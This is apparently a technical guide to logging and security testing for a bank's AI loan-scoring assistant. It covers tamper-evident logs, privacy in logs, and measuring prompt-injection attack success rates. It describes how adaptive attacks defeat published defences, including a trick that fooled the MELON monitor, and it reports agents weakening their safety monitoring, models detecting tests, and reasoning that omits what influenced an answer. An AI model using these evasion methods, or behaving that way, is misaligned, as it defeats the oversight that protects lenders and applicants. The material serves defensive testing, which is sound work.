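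EU banks are already subject to a binding rule on logging. It is part of the regulation that supplies the technical detail of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and Springlex reproduces it in *Article 12 Logging* (2024). Financial entities have to identify the events they will log, set retention periods, protect the logs, and record enough detail to detect anomalous activity effectively.

The two standards are meant to work together. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical layer and prEN 18229-1 as the layer that ties it to the AI Act. Under a 1991 agreement, ISO and its European counterpart avoid writing competing standards.

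Neither prEN 18229-1 nor ISO/IEC 24970 is a published European standard yet. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026, when the European draft had only just gone out for comment, and *AI Act and Standardization* listed both as under development in July. In mid-November, the German project page for CEN-CENELEC's adoption of the ISO text called the international edition "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still marked the European version as a final draft. In Europe, prEN 18229-1 is planned for publication on 30 May 2027 and ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027.

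These dates miss the end-of-2026 target for the AI Act standards. To meet that target, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had agreed on exceptional measures, including letting a draft skip its final vote if the comment round went well. If the new dates hold, the bank will have about six months between publication and 2 December 2027, when its duties under the AI Act begin. That is too little time to redesign a logging system, so the bank should build from the drafts now and note which edition it used.

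### OpenTelemetry

The standards don't specify field names or how to move entries between programs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to monitor software, has conventions for both. It represents a job as a trace, made up of timed steps called spans. Each span carries the identifiers of its trace and its parent span, so a search tool can reassemble the steps even when different servers recorded them.

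| What the bank wants to record | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|
| Model requested; model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`; `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| Tool and individual call | `gen_ai.tool.name`; `gen_ai.tool.call.id` |
| Tokens read and written | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`; `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| Text of prompts and answers | `gen_ai.input.messages`; `gen_ai.output.messages`; off by default |
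| Officer's decision | None; the bank defines its own |

Shared names matter most when a system combines products from several suppliers. If one product records the model under "engine" and another records it under "deployment", a search for every decision made by version 3.2 will miss some. The generative AI conventions were still marked as in development at the start of 2026, so the bank should record which version of them it follows.

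OpenTelemetry comes from performance monitoring, where losing an occasional record does little harm. The standard component for sending spans in batches holds a limited number in memory, 2,048 by default, and drops new ones when the queue is full. An attacker who floods the assistant with requests could therefore cause some records of the attack to be lost. The bank can use the same field names for its audit log, but needs a delivery method that keeps each entry until the log server has confirmed receiving it. OpenTelemetry does not record prompts and answers by default because they often contain personal data. This suits most companies, but a bank that forgets to change the setting will have no record of any hidden instruction to examine after an attack.

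### Storage, sampling and retention

The volume is modest. At an average of 8 kB per entry, the log grows by

10,000 applications × 15 events × 8 kB = 1.2 GB a day,

or about 220 GB in six months. At a typical cloud price of about $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing that much costs less than $5 a month. A service that also makes the entries searchable might charge $0.50 for each gigabyte it takes in, which adds about $18 a month. Copies of the uploads would cost more. Three documents of 500 kB per application add up to 15 GB a day, or 2.7 TB in six months, which is a good reason to refer to the case archive instead of copying from it.

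At these prices the bank doesn't need to sample (keep only some of the entries), but a company with a thousand times the traffic might. If it kept nine entries in ten, chosen independently at random, and each application had 15 entries, only 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of applications would have a complete log. Keeping or discarding all of an application's entries together avoids this, but a 10% sample still has a 90% chance of missing any particular attack. Some systems wait until a job ends and keep its entries only if it was slow or caused an error. This works well for finding faults but poorly for finding injections, which can look like normal work. It is safer to keep every tool call and every change to a record, and sample only technical measurements such as memory use.

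How long to keep log entries depends on how long the harm takes to appear. Suppose the assistant approves a loan in January because of a forged income. The borrower stops paying in July, and the bank declares a default in October. If the bank kept entries for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, then in July it would have deleted the ones that explain the score. The fraud ring's scheme takes even longer, because it succeeds only after the bank retrains its model. Two years of entries take up about 880 GB and cost less than $20 a month to store, so the only good reason for a shorter period is privacy.

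### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder's next step, or a dishonest administrator's, may be to edit the log. The signed manifest that protects training data doesn't suit a file that grows by 150,000 entries a day. A hash chain does. The log server calculates each entry's hash from its content together with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*)

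A short log with invented hashes might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant drafts a score of 41 | 0000… | 8c2f… |
| 2 | Officer approves the loan | 8c2f… | d19a… |
| 3 | Officer changes the applicant's account number | d19a… | 37be… |

If someone changes the 41 to 95, the hash of entry 1 changes, say to e604…, and no longer matches the 8c2f… stored in entry 2. A careful intruder will then recalculate entries 2 and 3. SHA-256 uses no secret key, so anyone who can write to the whole file can produce a new, consistent chain.

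Deleting the end of the log is even easier. An officer who wants to hide the change of account number only has to remove entry 3. Entries 1 and 2 still match, and nothing in them shows that a third existed.

Both problems can be solved by storing a record of the log, called an anchor, where the intruder can't change it. Every ten minutes, the log server sends the number of entries and the latest hash to an independent party, such as a timestamping service that signs and dates them. If the anchor records three entries ending in 37be…, a log with only two entries or a different third hash is evidence of tampering. The intruder can still alter entries that have arrived since the last anchor, about 1,000 at the bank's average rate. The intruder could also stop the anchors from being sent, so the independent party should raise an alarm when one doesn't arrive.

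A chain is awkward to use when an outsider wants to check one entry. To verify entry 61,482 against the day's anchor, a regulator would need the data behind all the later entries too, most of which concern other applicants. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, until a single root hash is left for the bank to anchor. With four entries, A to D, the tree works as follows:

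1. The bank hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
2. It hashes AB and CD together to get the root, and anchors the root.
3. To prove that C is in the log, it hands over C, the hash of D, and AB.
4. The regulator combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the anchored root.

The regulator never sees A, B or D. Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold. Seventeen levels hold 131,072 and 18 hold 262,144, so a proof for one of 150,000 entries needs at most 18 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 576 bytes, compared with 1.2 GB for the day's log. Certificate Transparency, the public system for detecting falsely issued website certificates, uses trees of this kind.

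As with the signed manifest, the hashes protect a false entry just as well as a true one.

### Keeping the log out of the assistant's reach

The assistant's own account of its actions is poor evidence, because a model that follows an injected instruction to change a record may also follow one to leave the change out of the log. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring meant to watch them.

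The bank should have components other than the assistant write the log entries. The tool gateway, which sits between the model and its tools, records each call before passing it on. The case system keeps a separate log of each change it accepts or refuses. The assistant's credentials give it no access to either log, to the settings that control logging, or to the server that runs the logging software. Administrators of the assistant should not administer the log server, because one stolen password would then give an intruder access to both.

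Two independent records also make omissions visible. If the gateway passed on 10,000 drafts on Tuesday and the case system accepted 10,003, either the gateway lost three log entries or something bypassed the gateway. One query can compare the totals each night.

The bank also has to decide what the assistant does when logging fails. An attacker has a reason to disable the log first if the assistant keeps running without it, but if the assistant stops at once, anyone who can overload the log can halt lending. The gateway therefore stores entries locally when the log server is unavailable and sends them on later, which is practical because a full day's entries take up only 1.2 GB. If the local store fills up, the assistant can still answer questions but can no longer write drafts.

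### Full records and personal data

An investigator would want a log of everything the model read, but NCSC-FI, Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, advises against storing personal identity codes, credit card numbers, sensitive personal data, passwords or the content of private communications in logs. A loan application can contain most of these. A payslip may show a trade union subscription, which the GDPR classes as sensitive, and officers will sometimes paste an applicant's email into the question box.

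The bank can reduce this conflict by splitting the record in two. The event log holds the fields in the table above, with references and hashes in place of documents. A separate encrypted store holds the text that the model received, and opening it requires a case number, a reason and a second person's approval. Most questions, such as how many writes the case system refused on Tuesday, can be answered from the event log alone.

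Secrets need stricter treatment because a log often has more readers than the system it describes. If an access key for the credit bureau ends up in a stored prompt, every analyst who can search the log can read it. The gateway should add keys to requests itself, so they never pass through the model, and the log should record only which key the gateway used. Filters can remove text that looks like a password or card number before the bank stores it. They will miss some, so the bank has to change any secret that reaches the log.

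#### Deletion, access and legal holds

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the usual way to allow deletion is to keep personal data out of the chained entries and include only a hash of it. Before hashing the text, the bank adds a salt, a long random value stored with the text. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the text and the salt. The chain can still be verified, and without the salt nobody can test a list of likely incomes against the remaining hash.

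Applicants can also ask to see data about themselves, including log entries. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case in which a customer of Pankki S, a Finnish bank, wanted to know who had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why his data had been consulted, but not normally the employees' names. The loan bank therefore has to be able to export one applicant's entries without its officers' names or other people's data. In the example entry, it would have to black out case number 47790, which belongs to somebody else.

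The log also matters to officers because it records how quickly each of them works and how often they overrule the assistant. If the bank used AI to evaluate officers from those entries, that AI could count as a second high-risk system.

A legal hold suspends deletion because the bank expects a lawsuit or an investigation, and it can cover far more data than the bank planned for. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The obligation continued until late September. The bank should be able to place a hold on individual cases, so that a dispute about 301 altered records does not lead it to keep two years of everybody's applications indefinitely.

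#### What de-identification can do

De-identification removes the link between data and the person it describes. Replacing names with codes is the easiest method, but it is often too weak. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed this in *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), using three months of card payment records from 1.1 million people, with no names or account numbers. The place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. An application that lists an employer, an income, a district and a date is probably about as distinctive.

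Stronger de-identification can also destroy evidence. If the bank deletes employers' names from the log, nobody will notice that 200 borrowers list the same fictitious employer. A keyed hash preserves that pattern because it always gives the same employer the same code. Unlike an ordinary hash, it requires a secret key, so outsiders cannot calculate the codes from a list of companies. An analyst who sees 200 borrowers with employer "k7Q2" can ask the key's holder to look up the name. The data is still legally personal data because the bank can reverse the process, but an analyst's stolen laptop reveals much less.

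### Why a full log may still not explain an incident

#### Missing links between agents

Suppose the bank divides its assistant into one agent that reads documents, one that checks credit and one that writes drafts. If each agent starts a new trace, the drafting agent's log shows only a request from another trusted agent, and the payslip that caused the request appears in a different log under a different trace identifier. Every message between agents should include the original trace identifier and the identity of the user on whose behalf the work began. Shared files need the same information, because one agent can leave a note that another reads days later.

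Commercial products vary in what they record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 agents. Twelve offered users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. For many of the business products, the public documentation did not make clear whether customers could trace individual runs. A bank should find out whether it can do so before it buys, because a supplier cannot provide a trace that its product never recorded.

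An agent's own log can also miss what its tools do. A coding agent may record that it ran a test script, but not that the script opened a network connection and sent out a file. *AgentSight* (2025), by Yusheng Zheng and colleagues, observes the agent from the operating system. It captures the agent's traffic with the model and the activity of every program the agent starts, then matches the two. The agent's code needs no changes, and the slowdown was less than 3%. The loan assistant cannot run programs, so everything it does to a case is visible at the gateway and in the case system. But the bank's programmers may well use agents that need this kind of monitoring.

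Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had language models look for the cause. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. *TRAIL*, a test published the same year by the company Patronus AI, used 148 traces containing 841 errors that people had marked. The best model scored 11% at identifying both the type and location of an error. Newer models probably do considerably better, but the logs in both studies contained the evidence, and the task is harder for an investigator whose log has gaps.

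#### Clocks that disagree

Suppose the case system's clock is four seconds slow. The assistant reads the payslip at 10:42:07 and attempts the forbidden change at 10:42:09, but the case system records the attempt at 10:42:05. When the logs are sorted by time, the attempt comes before the reading of the payslip, so the payslip appears not to have caused it. Belgium's CyberFundamentals framework, as reproduced by the compliance software vendor Cyberday, requires organisations to synchronise the clocks used for their logs with an authoritative source. The regulation under the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial entities to do the same.

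Synchronised clocks still differ by some milliseconds, so parent identifiers are a better guide to the order of events that are close together. Timestamps in local time can also be ambiguous. In most of the EU, 02:30 happens twice on the last Sunday in October, and an entry in local time doesn't show which one it refers to. UTC avoids this problem because its times don't repeat. The ISO draft accepts timestamps without a time zone only if the time zone can be determined another way.

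#### Logs that nobody reads

Verizon, the American telecoms company, reported in its 2010 study of data breaches that 86% of the victims had evidence of the breach in their logs. The figure is old, but logs can still be too long for a person to read. At one second per entry, a person would need almost 42 hours to read the 150,000 entries the loan assistant produces in a day.

The bank therefore has to decide in advance which patterns a program should look for and who must respond. Refused writes, hidden text in uploads and missing anchors are good patterns to start with. Someone should also plant a harmless test event each month, such as an attempt to write to a dummy case, and measure how long a person takes to react. If nobody reacts, the bank has found the gap without a real attack. NCSC-FI recommends starting with a little logging and adding detail as needed, because useful entries are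 hard to find when a system records everything from the first day. That is good advice for technical measurements, but the bank should keep full records of actions that change a case from the start, because it cannot recover what it did not record. For those actions, it should limit the number of alerts instead.

#### Explanations that are not causes

The assistant writes a justification for every score, but an investigator can't rely on it to explain the score because it is also model output and the same hidden text can influence it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1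 39%. Later models may mention such influences more often, but the bank cannot tell from a justification alone whether it left something out.

An experiment gives better evidence. Because the log identifies the model, the system prompt, the retrieved policy and the exact input, the bank can run the application again without the suspicious line and compare the scores. One run of each version is not enough. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that they asked a model the same question 1,000 times with its randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers, because the way a server groups requests slightly changes the arithmetic. The bank might therefore run each version 20 times. If the score is above 90 in 19 runs with the hidden line and never above 45 without it, the line very probably caused the high score, whatever reason the justification gives.

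## Testing security before release and after every change

The bank can use its logs to find out why a doctored payslip received a score of 95, but only after an officer has seen that score. In security testing, the bank runs the same kind of experiment before release, with payslips it has doctored itself. The web portal, servers and staff accounts need the usual software security tests. The model also needs repeated tests, because it may ignore a hidden instruction 99 times and follow it the hundredth. The result is therefore a rate, usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

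A 1% attack success rate is encouraging if skilled people spent a month attacking the system, but it means almost nothing if someone just pasted in ten phrases from the internet. Before testing, the bank therefore has to decide what security claim it is making and which attackers that claim covers.

### The claim, the attacker and the budget

Nobody can test whether the assistant "is secure". A test needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and a draft from August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), likewise builds each assessment around the organisation's own objectives. For hidden instructions, the bank might write down two claims:

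- No upload can make the assistant change another applicant's case.
- Fewer than one hidden instruction in 1,000 raises an applicant's score by 20 points or more.

Ordinary code determines whether an upload can change someone else's case, because the assistant's credential opens only one case. Testers can check this by replacing the model with a script that requests every forbidden change, which is the worst that a manipulated model could do. The system passes only if every request fails, since a single success reveals a fault that a programmer can find and fix.

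Whether hidden text can raise a score depends on the model, so testers have to compare scores with and without it over many attempts and use statistics to judge the result.

Testers next decide how much to assume the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its outputs with their probabilities, and attackers who see only the outputs. A loan applicant sees even less, just a letter of approval or refusal. But the bank adapted its model from one that anyone can download, so a broker can practise on the original, and former bank officers may remember how the scoring works. It is safer to assume, as cryptographers have long done, that the attacker knows everything about the system except its secret keys.

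Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker get past it, as Nasr and colleagues showed with a defence called MELON. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. An automated attacker that didn't know this design succeeded 76% of the time. The success rate rose to 95% when an attacker who knew the design added a line telling the model to ignore the attacker's instruction if it was only summarising.

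The last consideration is the attackers' budget. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether a defence works at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break. A bank can allow less, but it should fix the number of attempts and working days in advance and report them with the result.

### Choosing the attacks

The CEN-CENELEC draft has a clause on verification and testing, with headings for the kinds of test below, the attacker's assumed knowledge, the acceptance criteria and when in a system's life to test.

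| Test in the draft | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | Plant loans from invented employers in a copy of the training data, retrain, and compare scores |
| Adversarial testing | Add faint specks to scanned payslips; hide instructions in uploads |
| Confidentiality | Try to recover past applicants' data or the system prompt from the assistant's answers |
| Model or algorithm exploitation | Send documents designed to use up computing time |
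| Composite and red-team testing | Combine a hidden instruction with a stolen officer's password and a flood of requests to the log server |

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs attack the system as an adversary would, by any route that works. The combined test is included because several weaknesses that look minor separately may be serious together. The draft has no separate heading for prompt injection tests, so the bank has to include them under adversarial testing, where they deserve most of the effort.

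### What adaptive attacks achieve

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and revises when it fails. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the difference this makes. It used the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to injection. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's messaging, banking and travel settings, so an attacker may not need to know exactly what the agent is doing.

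Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences whose reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. They automated the attacks with a program that repeatedly proposes injections, scores how close each one came to the goal, and writes variations on the best. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to more than 95%. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on example attacks, it rose from 2% to 96%.

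All 12 defences try to make the model or a separate filter recognise or resist an attack. None restricts what the model can do afterwards, so these results aren't evidence against the design patterns that keep untrusted text from influencing decisions.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers in which people attacked AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, left no sign of that action in the agent's final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

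Those percentages depend heavily on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it looked promising. The overall success rate was 3.2% across all attempts but 12.8% across the 67,634 submissions. Participants could also see the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack.

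The transfer results matter more to the bank. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, succeeded on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this asymmetry. A bank with an open-weight model should therefore test it with attacks developed against stronger models, because a broker may be able to obtain them ready-made.

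By autumn 2026, human attackers' prompt injections from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind researchers built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents. Each team starts with a strategy, tests its injections on the target, shares notes on a whiteboard and can look up the other teams' best attempts. This swarm could still reliably trick models that had seemed robust. Every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable, so a system can become less secure even if nobody changes it.

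Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for current models in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites and tested seven models against 1,024 of them. If an injection failed, a program revised it using the agent's response, for up to 64 tries.

| Model | Original injection | After up to 64 tries | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change a record or take an action |
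|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attempts in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, but both the tasks and the attacker's persistence differed from those behind the table. The table is also worrying for the loan assistant in particular, because a false score is a changed answer, the kind of goal that attackers reached most often, and because DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 are open-weight models like the bank's.

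### Why benchmark scores mislead

Most published attack success rates still come from tests without an adaptive attacker. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that researchers usually test with a fixed set of injections. Such a set takes little effort to run and gives everyone the same test, but it shows only how a system handles attacks that its developers could have read beforehand.

Test items can also leak. A model that has seen a benchmark's injections in training may resist them but fail to resist reworded versions. Agents with internet access can look up answers during the test. CAISI searched its records and found that OpenAI's o3 had downloaded a newer version of a program to see how the maintainers had fixed the bug o3 was supposed to fix. One remedy is to keep the items secret. In July, NIST (2026) started a programme that tests volunteers' models on data in a closed environment. The bank can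 do this on a small scale by writing its own test applications and never sending them to an outside service.

Some models behave differently when they detect a test. A hundred applications from "Test Person", all dated the same morning, would be an obvious clue, so the bank should invent applicants with plausible histories and submit their applications through a copy of the normal portal. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the US, Britain and the EU, recommends reporting any sign that a model has detected a test. It also warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

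Many benchmarks also use obviously criminal goals, such as stealing passwords. A model may refuse because the request looks harmful, even though it would have followed a harmless-looking instruction from the same source. Kurakin and colleagues avoid this by choosing random, innocent goals. In one of their scenarios, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the injection tries to make the agent record someone's vital signs. The bank's attackers can also use text that looks harmless, since "income verified" is a normal phrase in a loan file.

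#### Errors in the test itself

A program usually decides whether each attack succeeded, and it can be badly wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark that counted 43 injections as attempts, although 39 of them never reached the agent. The grader also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the agent used it for the user's own task. On the same recorded runs, this method gave a success rate of 21.7%, while checking what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%. One model's reported rate fell from 62.8% to zero in the corrected test.

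Shaw's corrected software does not start a test if there is nowhere to insert the injection, if the agent has no reason to read it, or if the attacker's goal is impossible. For the loan assistant, the simplest check is to look in the log for the text that the model received. If the software that reads payslips dropped the white text, the model never received the injection, and the test does not show whether it would have resisted.

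Language models can make errors when they grade attacks. In *INFUSE*, a language model counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while fixed rules counted 15.4% of the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because an attack can fool the grader instead of the target. The bank should define success in code where it can, for example as a 20-point rise in the score. Otherwise, a person needs to check a sample of the grader's verdicts, including attacks marked as failures. Language models can also help find suspicious cases in long records, and NIST found that they did this best with concrete examples of what to flag and what not to flag.

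The test also needs honest applications, because without them a filter that rejected everything would get a perfect score. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate general-purpose model at detecting injections, but it wrongly flagged about 14–15% of harmless web pages. A similar rate at the bank would hold up about 1,400 honest applications a day. A small model the researchers trained for the task wrongly flagged 1–7% of harmless pages. Testing the detector alone is not enough, because in 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model had recognised it as an attack when asked separately.

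#### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST has begun to turn such lessons into guidance. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomed the draft but objected that it treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Repeated runs are also needed to distinguish an agent that always fails on the same ten tasks from one that fails on a different ten each time, which is harder to manage.

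NAAIMES built on the NIST draft in July. One of its rules is to divide the test items before starting: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the test, and the rest for the final result. CAISI similarly held back tasks from the people writing its attacks. The bank also needs this separation, because a developer who adjusts the system prompt until it stops 500 particular injections hasn't shown that it stops any others.

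The NIST draft and NAAIMES help the bank run and record a test properly, but the bank has to get its attacks from elsewhere. The NIST draft deals with automated benchmarks, and NAAIMES explicitly leaves out red teaming.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the bank makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, it can ask how high *p* could be before such a result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring:

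(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

This is the 95% upper bound, so 300 attempts with no successes are compatible with a success rate of almost 1%. After *n* failures and no successes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which makes it higher for small tests. The model whose rate fell to zero in Shaw's corrected test had read the injection in only 41 cases, so its true rate could still be about 7%.

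For the loan assistant, 1% is too high. If 100 applications a day carry a hidden instruction, the chance that at least one succeeds on a given day is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Over a year, the bank should expect 365 successes. That is the figure behind the threat model's estimate of €1.2 million in bad loans.

The bank can work backwards from the loss it is willing to bear. Each success costs about €3,300 on average, because a third of the €10,000 loans are never repaid. If the bank accepts a loss of €120,000 a year, it can tolerate 36 successes among 36,500 hidden instructions, or about one in 1,000. This is where the pass mark in its claim comes from. The number of attempts it needs depends on how many succeed:

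| Successes in the test | Attempts needed to show a rate below 1% | Attempts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The bank should choose a row before it starts testing, because a tester who keeps adding attempts until the result looks good has more than a 5% chance of passing a system that should fail. It makes sense to run a much smaller trial first, though. If the assistant is as weak as the undefended open-weight model that followed 30% of injections, 20 attempts will almost certainly reveal it, since the chance that none succeeds is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%.

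Shaw calculates that a test comparing two defences needs 62 attack scenarios for each defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35%. Only 43 scenarios were available, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the defences are equally effective.

### When attempts are not independent

These formulas give wrong answers if the attempts resemble or influence each other, as they often do in practice.

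CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on the first attempt to 80% after all 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. Some tasks evidently succeeded almost every time and others almost never, which the average concealed. For the same reason, ten injections repeated 30 times each are closer to ten independent attempts than to 300. If all ten injections fail every time, the upper bound on the success rate is about 26%, not 1%. NIST AI 800-3 describes statistical models that estimate this kind of uncertainty more precisely for benchmark results.

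Attackers also learn from their failures. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate, 64 independent attempts per task would succeed at least once on 27% of tasks, but the attacker that revised its injections succeeded on 65%. The same calculation overestimates the attacker's success against Claude Sonnet 5. It predicts 73% from the original rate of 2.05%, but the attacker succeeded on only 31% of tasks, presumably because the model's weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks and repeated attempts on the others failed.

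A successful attack can also work across many scenarios and models. One participant in Gray Swan's competition wrote all 63 versions of an injection that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and it worked in 21 scenarios on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval is probably too narrow, because a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes and the attempts were therefore not independent.

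If a broker discovers a hidden line that always works and sells it to every client, the assistant could face no successful attacks for 99 days and then 100 on the next day. The average is still 1%, but that single day costs the bank about €330,000. The bank should therefore count how many *different* attacks worked and how widely each one applies. It should also hold back applications when high scores suddenly cluster around one broker, to limit the damage of a bad day.

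### Who should test, and with what access

The assistant's developers should attack it first, because they know its weaknesses best. Nasr and colleagues give the same advice to researchers who propose a defence. But the developers also have a release date to meet and may share the assumptions that caused the weaknesses. The bank should therefore follow ETSI's recommendation to use independent testers as well. These testers can be a separate team inside the bank, as long as they don't report to the manager who wants the release.

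Outside testers bring attacks that are new to the bank, but their results can be hard to compare between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tested a new model with Shade, its automated attacker. Shade placed injections in 85 recorded agent sessions, at points that a real attacker could reach. The report warns against close comparisons between models because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. A low success rate against a different model may partly reflect that training rather than the model's resistance to attack.

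Testers need a full copy of the system, including its filters, permissions and document-reading software, because an attack may work only when these parts interact. They also need the system prompt, a description of every defence, the logs, and a way to reset the copy after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also recommend giving human attackers the details of all defences. A tester who sees only the loan portal would spend most of the budget discovering details that a former employee already knows.

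Running the attacks both with and without the filters gives the bank two useful success rates. The rate without filters is the one the bank would face if an attacker found a way around them. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini models without the separate protections that surround them, so they measured the model and not the product.

Testers need written permission that states which systems they may attack, when they must stop, and who receives the findings. They can test without real customers' files or credentials for the live case system.

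### Reporting and the dispute over publication

A test report should let someone else repeat the test. NAAIMES advises keeping complete records of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all settings. For a security test, the bank should also record the attacker's knowledge and budget, the number of different attacks, how it graded success, and any attempts that never reached the model. A manager can weigh a finding such as "no successes in 3,000 attempts, using 600 different injections, by two testers who knew the system prompt", but not "passed red teaming", which omits how many attacks were tried and what the testers knew.

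How much of this to make public is disputed. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could misuse their attack methods, but argue that secrecy is worse because organisations would keep relying on defences that only appear to work. Their results support this argument, since developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences they broke. The argument against publishing is that prompt injection has no patch, so a published injection may keep working for years.

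Most researchers now withhold their strongest attacks. Kurakin and colleagues regard the concern about misuse as legitimate but point out that, as a result, hardly anyone can repeat earlier tests when a new model appears. The only attacker they found that others could run, Siren, performed poorly even against older models.

Gray Swan and its partners published only the test environment and 95 attacks that worked on an open-weight Qwen model but not on any closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American institutes everything. This protects users of closed models better than it protects the bank, because the published attacks work on a model like the bank's. But the bank can add all 95 to its tests immediately, and it would be worse off if only brokers had them.

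The bank could share all of its own results with its supervisor and the base model's publisher, tell loan officers which kinds of document to distrust, and publish the method and success rates without the injections. It should warn the officers without waiting for a fix, since there may never be one.

### When to test again

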